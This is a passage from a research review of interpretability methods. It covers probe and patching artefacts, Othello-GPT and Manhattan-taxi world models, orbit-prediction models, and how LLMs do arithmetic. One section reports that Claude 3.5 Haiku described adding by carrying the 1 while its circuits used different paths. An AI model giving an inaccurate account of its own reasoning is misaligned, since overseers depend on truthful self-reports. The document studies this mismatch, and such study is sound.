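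If every input has its own activations, a mapping can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm on that input, and label the activations with the algorithm's variables. When researchers swap a variable, the mapping only has to find some activations that make the network give the required answer. The algorithm then passes every test, but it is the mapping that runs it. Flexible probes have the same fault. With flexible enough mappings, Sutter and colleagues reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on the task with John and Mary, even in randomly initialised language models that can't do the task at all.

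Researchers can restrict the mapping, for example to a rotation, which is too simple to run an algorithm by itself. But this assumes that models store variables along straight directions, and a model that stores them differently would fail the test even if it followed the algorithm. The restriction also isn't enough, since Makelov and colleagues found their misleading direction with a rotation. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. Researchers can still report the accuracy for mappings of increasing complexity and test each one on a random network. If a mapping does equally well there, its success is not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

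### Evidence that an explanation is not an artefact

The direction for name order in GPT-2's residual stream is one finding that has survived such doubts. Makelov and colleagues knew from earlier work which attention components use the order of the names to pick one, so they calculated, without DAS, the direction to which those components are most sensitive. It had a similarity of 0.78 to the direction found with DAS, on a scale where 1 is identical and two random directions would typically score about 0.03. They also found that the components thought to produce the name-order signal do write to the name-order direction. The evidence therefore covers how the signal gets there and how later components use it, as well as the effect of the patch.

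Researchers should also check that patched activations stay within the range that real inputs produce. In the invented layer, b was always 0 until the patch set it to 1, which is reason enough to distrust the result.

An intervention used to explain a model's mistakes should produce mistakes of the same kind. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B that often tried to use buttons or search boxes that weren't on the web page. Its natural mistakes were plausible, such as a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". When the researchers amplified one MLP layer, the agent also named something that wasn't there, but the name was a meaningless string of letters and zeros. Amplifying that layer can break the agent, but this doesn't show that the layer causes the natural mistakes.

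Aghzal and colleagues corrected 85% of the model's mistakes by steering it along a direction that a probe had found, but this also made 7% of its valid actions invalid. Steering became much less effective after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions. Changing selected attention and MLP components corrected at most 8.9% of mistakes. The study covers only one fairly small model, but it shows that researchers can control a behaviour without being able to explain it.

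An explanation should also do clearly better than its rivals. If an algorithm reaches an interchange intervention accuracy of 90% on new inputs, that is impressive when a rival algorithm reaches 30% with the same kind of mapping and the original algorithm reaches 20% on a random network, but it means little when those figures are 88% and 85%. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims about models' internals, and comparisons like these would help to meet both demands.

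The most independent check of a circuit account uses no interventions. Researchers can use the account to predict which ordinary inputs the model will get right and which it will get wrong, and write these predictions down before running the model. From the account of the name circuit, for example, they would predict that GPT-2 Small wrongly answers "Mary" for the sentence about John's lost wallet. If it answers "John", either the account is wrong or other parts of the model can override the circuit, and researchers would have to find out which.

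## Whether decoded world states go with robust behaviour

A world-state representation is a model's internal encoding of the situation that its input describes. If this representation is accurate and the model uses it, we might expect the model to cope when the situation becomes unusual. Researchers have tested this mainly on small transformers trained for a single task, because they always know the true state in a game or on a street map.

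### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Someone reading a list of moves therefore has to follow the whole game to know what colour a disc is now.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from lists of moves such as E3, D3, C4. They didn't give it the rules or the board. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token with random starting values, so the model started with no information about which squares were neighbours. They trained one version, the "synthetic" model, on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 human championship games.

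On games it hadn't seen, the synthetic model's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new model on the rest. Its error rate was still 0.02% on games it could not have seen.

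They then trained a probe for each square to predict from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network.

The causal evidence comes from adjusting the activations until the probe reported a different colour on one square, then comparing the model's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that legal play can never produce, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive, because the model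 can't have learned what to do on those boards from any game in its training data.

*Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Li's article in The Gradient, explains the experiment with a story about a crow. The crow sits outside a window, hears two people call out their Othello moves, and starts calling out legal moves too. Later, one of the players finds birdseed on the windowsill arranged like the board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position. Li concludes that the crow has a usable model of the game, but does not comment on whether it "understands" what it hears.

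### Mine and yours

The failure of the linear probes was puzzling because networks often store information along straight directions. Neel Nanda resolved this by changing the probes' labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" meant the colour of whoever had just moved. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a 2025 essay by Melanie Mitchell, reports that linear probes with these labels were right 99.5% of the time.

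Some arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 if Black has just moved and −1 if White has. If the model stores whether a disc is "mine", it stores

m = c × t

If a disc stays black for four moves, m is +1, −1, +1, −1. A linear probe for "black" needs a direction along which the sign stays the same throughout, and m does not provide one. A probe with a hidden layer can recover the colour by multiplying m by t. This second probe was therefore probably doing a small calculation of its own, but on information present in the model.

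The peer-reviewed version of this work, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), uses the weights of Li and colleagues' synthetic model, so the 99.5% figure applies to the model trained on random games. When the researchers changed the encoded board directly, the predicted moves changed to match.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven models, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They trained each model on Othello moves and then tried to match the features learned by different models, without labelling any squares. The matching was up to 99% accurate, which they consider much stronger evidence that such models learn the board. It is good evidence that different networks learn similar features, but the features could agree for another reason, such as all the models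 tracking which moves are legal. The result therefore supports the board hypothesis best in combination with the probes and interventions.

### Two routes to the same corner

None of these experiments tests whether a model's behaviour fits one consistent world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests for this that use only the model's outputs.

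On a street grid, going one block north and then one block east leads to the same corner as going east and then north. The same directions are possible after either route, so a model that represents the map correctly should accept the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues call this compression.

"North, east, east" leads to corner 7 instead. From both 6 and 7 the driver can go west, east or south, so the next step alone can't show whether a model tells the two corners apart. A longer continuation such as "east, east" can, because it is possible from 6 but runs off the map from 7. A model passes the second test, distinction, if it accepts such continuations from the corner where they are possible and rejects them from the other.

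The principle comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. If two states are different, some sequence is possible from one and impossible from the other, but that sequence may be long. Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions. A high rate of legal moves can therefore be very weak evidence that a model tracks the state.

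### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested this on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. They wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

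All three models gave valid routes through Manhattan between 96% and 99% of the time for pairs of places that hadn't appeared together in training, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each step, they had a fixed chance of replacing the model's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest with traffic | Random walks |
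| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next step is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression tests passed | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinguishing continuations recognised | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per step | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

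The first model's training routes averaged about 38 steps, judging by the size of its dataset. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about 68% of routes that long would have no detour (0.99^38 ≈ 0.68). The model completed 69%. By this rough estimate, a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail to complete a route.

The probe would have been a poor warning of failure on detours, since it found the right intersection 91% of the time in a model that almost never recovered from one. It did rank the random-walk model first, but few people would have guessed from probe accuracies of 91% and 99% that the models would score 8% and 100% on detours.

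The compression test underestimated the random-walk model, which failed it half the time but handled most detours. This may be because the test is very strict. For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the model accepted all of them after the other. The model accepted a continuation if it gave every step a probability above 1%, and one rejection counted as a failure. A model with a 2.3% chance of rejecting each continuation would fail about half of the tests, because 0.977^30 ≈ 0.5. The distinction scores matched the detour results more closely.

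Even the random-walk model was robust only to some changes. When Vafa and colleagues chose starting points and destinations at random from the whole city, instead of following the pattern of the model's training data, about 20% of its routes were invalid. They also drew the map implied by the model's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing above other streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random slips.

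### The same tests on Othello-GPT

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two models that Li and colleagues had trained. They replaced some of a model's moves with other legal ones and checked whether it could finish the game without an illegal move.

| | Championship games | Random games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal first choices | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares misread by the best flexible probe | 9.4% | 1.7% |
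| Compression tests passed | 0% | 98% |
| Distinguishing continuations recognised | 27% | 100% |
| Legal games, 1% chance of a replaced move | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games, 10% chance | 5% | 97% |
| Legal games, 50% chance | 1% | 99% |

The model trained on random games passed every test. It kept making legal moves even when Vafa and colleagues always substituted the legal move it had given the lowest probability. Nanda found a linear representation of the board in this same model, which makes it the best case for the view that a decoded world state goes with robust behaviour.

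Vafa and colleagues say that the two models looked similar on the older tests, which were legal moves and probes, but Li and colleagues' figures suggest otherwise. The probe misread 9.4% of squares for one model and 1.7% for the other, which is about six and one of the 64 squares on an average board. These error rates were a warning sign, but only readers who considered the whole board instead of the average square would have noticed it.

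The championship model also had far less training data, so these results alone don't show whether it needed more games or more varied ones. The taxi results suggest that variety matters more, because the model trained on routes with traffic had more than ten times as many routes as the one trained on plain shortest routes but handled detours no better. Random walks reach places by many different paths and include turns that drivers wouldn't normally take, so a model can't predict them well by learning only the usual routes.

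### Planetary orbits

Detours test a model on the same task in an unfamiliar situation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could use what it had learned for a new task. They compared this to the step from Kepler, who described the shapes of planets' orbits, to Newton, who explained those shapes with a law of force that also applies to many other things.

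They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated orbits in 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a new task, to give the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the others badly.

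They also fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits some data, to describe the forces the model predicted. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

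They ran a similar test on Othello. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a few examples, and repeated this with many sets of labels. They then checked whether the model treated two lists of moves alike when they led to the same board, and differently when they led to different boards. For treating the same board alike, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than the 0.71 of a transformer with no earlier training. For treating different boards differently, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one scored 0.84.

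The models seem to have grouped boards by their legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the board, it often produced one with some wrong squares but exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They say the model recovered "enough of" the board for the original task.

This is hard to reconcile with Nanda's probes, which read nearly every square correctly. The results could both be right if the activations contain the whole board along with other information, such as which moves are legal, and fine-tuning on a few examples tends to make the model use the other information. In that case, decoding the board shows that it is available for a later task, but not that the model will use it when learning that task. Models that did better on these tests were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as saying which colour has more discs.

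### Kepler's model or Newton's

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, take *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* as evidence that models often fail to learn the mechanisms behind their data, so better methods for looking inside them wouldn't help. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, instead attribute its results to particular choices in how the model received and processed its data.

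Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens for neighbouring intervals started with unrelated random values, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A model that represents distances poorly has little chance of learning a law that depends on them.

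Liu and colleagues therefore trained new models on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the model could see. Two are enough to apply Newton's law, because over a short time step d

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + d² × acceleration

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is. A model that sees 100 positions has another option, which is to work out the ellipse that fits them and continue along it.

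| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R² of linear probes for force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² of linear probes for the shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Long-range predictions | Less accurate | More accurate |

Transformers can learn something close to Newton's description when the set-up favours it, but the model whose activations best encoded the force made worse predictions. Liu and colleagues think this is because fitting an ellipse to many positions is less sensitive to noise. They speculate that the Newtonian model would do better in situations unlike its training data, such as a new kind of orbit, but they didn't test this.

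The evidence that the model computes forces also comes only from probes. In these simulations the force depends only on the planet's position, which is part of the input, so an untrained network of the same design would be a useful comparison. To show that the model uses the force, researchers could change the encoded value and check whether the planet's predicted path changes to match.

The ellipse model also shows that a model can fail Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning test and still have a world state. An ellipse is a correct and compact description of an orbit. It is enough to predict a planet's next position, but a model that relies on it would have to learn more before it could predict the force.

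### Mitchell's assessment

In her 2025 essay, Mitchell counts an internal representation as a world model if it is causal, relevant to the model's tasks, easy to use, and abstract, meaning it is more than a large set of statistical associations. She compares a good world model to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that people can use to answer many questions about where the planets will be.

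Li and colleagues' first results didn't impress her, because a flexible probe might compute the board from a stored list of moves. Nanda's linear probes changed her mind, and she and some collaborators then tried and failed to disprove his claims. She accepts that Othello-GPT's encoding of the board is causal and relevant, but she doubts that it is abstract or easy to use, partly because later work suggested that the model computes the board with many local rules. She expects such a model to be brittle in new situations, such as Othello on a 10 by 10 board. She concludes that claims of abstract world models in large language models are "not yet supported by strong evidence".

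The 2024 detour tests are the strongest evidence against the view that Othello-GPT's local rules make it brittle. When researchers replaced half its moves with random ones, it still finished 99% of the games legally. In Li and colleagues' interventions, it predicted the right moves even on impossible boards. Whatever rules compute the board, the part of the network that chooses moves seems to treat the result as a board and not as a memory of particular games.

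This reply works for brittleness within ordinary Othello, but it doesn't show that the representation is abstract. The 2025 fine-tuning results support Mitchell on abstraction, since earlier training on Othello did not help a transformer treat identical boards alike on a new task. Her example is harder to test because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares. Researchers could add them and measure how many training games the model needs to learn the larger version. If it needs far fewer than a new model, some of what it learned about Othello applies beyond the 8 by 8 board.

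The reply is much weaker for large language models, which are the subject of Mitchell's conclusion. Training a network on 20 million games of Othello and nothing else strongly favours specialising in the board, but a language model's training covers a great many situations, most of them briefly.

### Pretrained language models

Some of Yuan and Søgaard's models were pretrained on general text before they learned Othello from lists of moves, so the experiment shows what such networks can learn rather than what they had already learned from text.

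Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested the behaviour of eight language models on seating puzzles. The models received statements about where three people were sitting, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". Two different sets of statements can leave the same arrangements possible, and a consistent reasoner would accept the same further statements after both. The compression tests checked whether the models did so. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed all the seats, but passed only 21% of the compression tests. Llama-3 70B solved 98% of the puzzles and passed 25% of the compression tests.

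This shows that the models were inconsistent, but they may still have had a record of the arrangements. Each compression test used five further statements, and a model failed if it judged any of them differently in the two cases. A model that had the right record but misjudged 16% of statements at random would give different answers to a statement about 27% of the time (2 × 0.16 × 0.84), so it would pass only about 21% of the tests (0.73^5). Researchers would have to decode the arrangements from the activations to find out whether GPT-4's record was wrong or it used a correct record unreliably. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

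Two studies of pretrained models, both covered earlier, come closer to testing decoding and robustness together. In the false-belief study, irrelevant wording affected both the encodings and the answers. The result for Aghzal and colleagues' web agent is less encouraging, because a small change to the prompt made steering much less effective. The link between a decoded state and behaviour can therefore weaken when the prompt's format changes.

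Posner and colleagues describe a similar pattern in models trained on data about single cells. One study found that the circuits in these models reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. Another found that such models predicted the effects of disturbing a gene no better than simpler methods did. Weak internal evidence went with weak performance on unfamiliar cases, but these aren't language models, and the two findings come from separate studies.

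### When a decoded state predicts robust behaviour

A decoded state is a good reason to expect robust behaviour when three conditions hold. The probe should recover the whole state, including after unusual sequences of events. Changing the state should change the output correctly, even for states the model has never encountered. The new situation should require the model to use the state in the same way as the original task. Othello-GPT met all three conditions when it was trained on random games, and it kept making legal moves after almost any detour.

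A decoded world state is a poor reason to expect robust behaviour when the probe has been accurate only on familiar routes, as with the taxi models, or when the model has to learn a new task, as in the fine-tuning experiments. A model learning a new task may have all the information it needs in its activations and still learn the task from something else.

It is unclear why the taxi models failed. After a detour, they may have stopped representing their location correctly, or they may have still represented it but been unable to plan a route from there. To find out, researchers could decode the current intersection just after each detour. If the model usually recovers when the probe identifies the correct intersection and usually fails when it doesn't, the decoded state predicts robustness on individual routes. Researchers could then take a failed route and patch in activations from a route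 without a detour that has reached the same intersection and has the same destination. If the model then completes the route, losing the state caused the failure; if it still fails, the problem is in how the model uses the state.

Researchers would also need to compare many models. They could train twenty on the same number of routes, varying only the share of routes that are random walks, from none to all. They could then test whether decoding and patching results on ordinary routes predict which models will handle detours more accurately than the rate of legal steps does. That rate could not distinguish the three models in the taxi study, because it rounded to 100% for all of them.

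A version for pretrained language models could use stories in which people move objects between boxes. Researchers would decode where each object is, then add pointless moves, reorder events without changing the outcome, and ask unfamiliar questions, such as which box would be the heaviest to lift. If correct decoding predicts correct answers across all these changes, and patching the correct locations into the model fixes wrong answers, there would be evidence beyond familiar questions that the model tracks the story. If the locations stay decodable but the answers become wrong, decoding them tells us little about whether the model is reliable.

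## What correct answers built from many heuristics show

Decoding the board from Othello-GPT shows that the model has worked out the position, but not how. A model can reach its answers with one general procedure or with a heuristic bundle, which is a set of many narrow rules whose combined outputs give the right answer. Some people treat a bundle as proof that a model doesn't understand what it is doing. Researchers have examined bundles most closely in arithmetic.

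### Neurons that vote

Nikankin and colleagues studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers up to 300. To find which components matter, they patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time, for example by copying its activation on "21+17=" into a run on "226−68=". They counted a component as important if this made 38, the answer to the first prompt, more likely and 158, the answer to the second, less likely.

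In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough to do addition. Heads like these copy the two numbers and the operation to the final position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. The researchers then patched individual neurons in those layers and found that about 200 per layer (1.5%), or 3,200 in total for each operation, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

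They plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers, and found five kinds of rule:

- Range: the neuron responds when one of the numbers, or the answer, lies in some interval. One neuron responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180.
- Remainder: it responds when a number or answer leaves a certain remainder, for example when the first number is even.
- Digit pattern: it responds to particular digits in particular places, such as a 6 in the tens place.
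- Equal numbers: it responds when both numbers are the same. In subtraction, such neurons promote the answer 0.
- Several results: in division only, it promotes a few unrelated answers.

A program counted a neuron as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. By this fairly lenient standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule.

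Many of these neurons raise the score of every answer that fits their rule. The table shows how this can single out 158 as the answer to 226−68. Nikankin and colleagues found rules of these kinds, but the equal votes in the table are invented.

| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer is between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
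| Answer is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

158 is the only number that satisfies all four rules, though no single rule identifies it. A real model has many more rules, and they overlap, so it can often lose one and still answer correctly. When Nikankin and colleagues ablated every neuron that followed a given rule, accuracy on the problems covered by that rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

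In a second experiment, ablating neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

These ablations are good evidence that the neurons help with the problems they respond to, but weaker evidence that they implement separate memorised rules, because a neuron in a general procedure would also matter most for the problems that activated it.

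### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced one sum in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement for its MLP layers out of 30 million features that are easier to label than neurons, and followed the influence of one feature on another. They found two paths for 36+59:

- Rough size: features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
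- Last digit: features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. If we simplify the last step to choosing the number with the right last digit that is closest to the estimate, the method gives the correct answer, 95, whenever the estimate is between 90 and 100. An estimate of 88 would give 85 and an estimate of 103 would give 105, both wrong by ten.

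Interventions support the idea that the model estimates the sum and works out its last digit separately. When the Anthropic team suppressed the features that combine a final 6 with a final 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, roughly as we would expect if it still had the estimate but had lost the last digit.

Claude said it had got 95 by carrying the 1, but neither path does that. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the sum in that conversation and found the same two paths, so the wording had not made Claude switch methods. They attribute the mismatch to a model learning the two skills differently. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training builds the circuits that do the addition without giving the model any description of them.

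Claude's explanation gives a correct method for addition but misdescribes how Claude itself adds. This mismatch isn't good evidence that Claude fails to understand addition. As Anthropic points out, people don't know all the details of how their own brains work either.

The model uses its features for the last digit in varied contexts that require addition. The one that combines 6 and 9 covers only that pair of digits, but it also responded in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so would end at minute 45. It responded too in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998.

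Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are successes. Their trace shows that Claude can add this way, but it doesn't show that Claude always does.

### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the way models represent numbers, and ended up describing addition as a trigonometric procedure. In GPT-J, they found that they could describe a number's activations with its position on a straight line and on four circles, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix. To add two numbers on a circle, the model only has to add their turns:

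| Numbers per turn | 36 | 59 | Total, ignoring whole turns | What it says about the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Its last two digits are 95 |

The straight line is still needed to tell 95 from 195, but it would be too imprecise on its own. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding numbers by their positions on the line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J.

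To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers took the part of a number's activations that the helix describes and patched it into a run with a different number. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the complete activations and 6.13 when they used a general-purpose summary of the same size as the helix. Patching had no such effect when they fitted a helix to the numbers in a shuffled order, so the method doesn't work with just any helix.

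They also worked out where the steps happen. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

which gives the position of the sum from the positions of the two numbers. Their account also fits Llama3.1-8B less well than GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and they think it likely that the Llama model uses modified methods.

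### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same neurons in different words. Suppose a neuron's input follows a wave that repeats every ten numbers. It peaks at 1 for sums ending in 5, and falls to 0.81 for those ending in 4 or 6 and 0.31 for those ending in 3 or 7. If the neuron responds only to values above 0.9, it responds only when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a digit-pattern heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that the neuron reads from the circle of 10.

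The paths in Claude also fit this explanation. The circles of 2, 5 and 10 encode the last digit, and the circle of 100 and the line encode the rough size. But the Anthropic team also found features for sums that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and waves don't describe these features well. So the circles are probably only part of how such models add.

Disagreement remains about the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. GPT-J might use the trigonometric identity, in which case one operation covers every pair of numbers, or it might store a separate result for each pair of last digits, as Claude seems to, which would take 100 rules for the last digit alone. Either method would produce the helix they found for the sum.

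Researchers could test this by ablating the neurons in layers 14 to 18 that respond most to a 6 and a 9. If GPT-J stores separate results, it should get sums with those last digits wrong and still get most others right. If it uses the identity, the errors should be spread across many pairs of digits.

Both accounts passed causal tests, and they had two models in common, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. This is a realistic example of what Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks, where several explanations could pass the same checks. The groups agree that a small share of the neurons is responsible for most of the computation, that MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer, and that many neurons respond to remainders or last digits. These findings are more trustworthy than the labels "algorithm" and "heuristics", because the groups reached them by different methods. An argument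 from either label to a claim about understanding relies on a step that nobody has observed in GPT-J.

### Othello-GPT's local rules

Like the arithmetic models, Othello-GPT may reach its answers by combining many rules. Nikankin and colleagues cite, as a parallel to their own work, a 2024 analysis of how the model trained on random games computes the board that linear probes can read, and how it then chooses legal moves.

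One of the rules they found shifts the model's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when someone plays on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, but it is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine". Later layers then correct the mistake, so the model takes more layers to settle on the board state.

The rules for legal moves are more exact. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. The researchers found neurons in three of the eight layers that together detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Removing one of these neurons usually made the corresponding move slightly less likely and left the others almost unchanged, but in the last layer it made the move more likely, by an average of 15%. The researchers suggest that this layer evens out the probabilities, because the model trained on games in which every legal move was equally likely.

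The researchers' best guess was that the model uses a set of independent rules, but they couldn't rule out that it also has one compact procedure.

A transformer may have to rely on many heuristics because it has a limited number of layers. A person can follow an Othello game by updating the board after every move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. By the time it has computed the board after one move, it has reached its late layers, and too few remain to compute the next board from that one. It therefore has to do much of the computation in parallel.

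By contrast, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, internally represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Training can therefore produce more than immediate reactions to patterns on the board.

### One procedure for every case

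The best example of a network that works without a bundle of heuristics is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 passes through this data, it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

By then the model was adding by rotation on five circles, much as GPT-J seems to do on four. Removing the frequencies of those five circles reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. In the arithmetic models, by contrast, no small set of rules works for every problem.

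The two models' procedures also developed differently. The small transformer gradually built the general circuit alongside its memorised answers, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped when it lost those answers. In Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues found the heuristics at the earliest stage they examined, after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps. The heuristics that lasted became more common over time, and the researchers found no sign that the model had replaced an earlier method.

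Even modular addition is not fully understood. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Nanda and colleagues couldn't fully isolate the trigonometric step either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. Researchers are still working out why training produces the circles, one subject of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

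The compact procedure also has limits. The network has no token for any number above 112, so it can't take 120+5 as input. The procedure covers every case only because the task has just 12,769 of them.

### From heuristics to "no understanding"

The argument against understanding is roughly that someone who understands addition has a method that works for any numbers, whereas a model with a bundle of heuristics has only rules for the patterns it happened to learn. On this view, the model must fail where no rule applies, and its right answers elsewhere are a kind of luck.

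But a bundle of heuristics can cover its whole domain. For example, 500 narrow rules can get all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 right. Suppose we divide the numbers into 20 bands of five. For each of the 400 pairs of bands, one rule estimates the sum as the total of the two middle values. For 36 and 59, the bands are 35 to 39 and 55 to 59, so the estimate is 37+57, or 94. The estimate is never off by more than 4. Another 100 rules, one for each pair of last digits, give the last digit of the sum. As in the simplified version of Claude's method, the right answer is always the number closest to the estimate that ends in that digit.

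The heuristics give correct answers throughout their range, but they would not work for larger numbers. Covering numbers up to 999 would take 40,000 rules for the bands, and each further digit would multiply that by 100. Both sides of the argument over whether the model understands are therefore partly right.

Narrow rules can also combine to carry out a general procedure. A sum carries into the hundreds column if the tens digits add up to 10 or more, or if they add up to 9 and the units digits add up to 10 or more. Fast adding circuits in computer chips make the binary versions of such checks in parallel. Each part follows a small local rule, but together the parts carry out exactly the schoolbook method for numbers of the length the circuit handles. To tell such a system from a patchwork of heuristics, researchers would have to show whether the rules have gaps and whether a short description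 generates them all, which labelling neurons one by one doesn't do.

The forum post *The Heuristics Hypothesis* goes further and argues that neural networks consist entirely of heuristics. In this view, networks generalise by combining learned rules in ways that didn't occur in training. If that is right, finding heuristics in a model can't count against that particular model's understanding, because we would find them in every model.

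### How bundles fail

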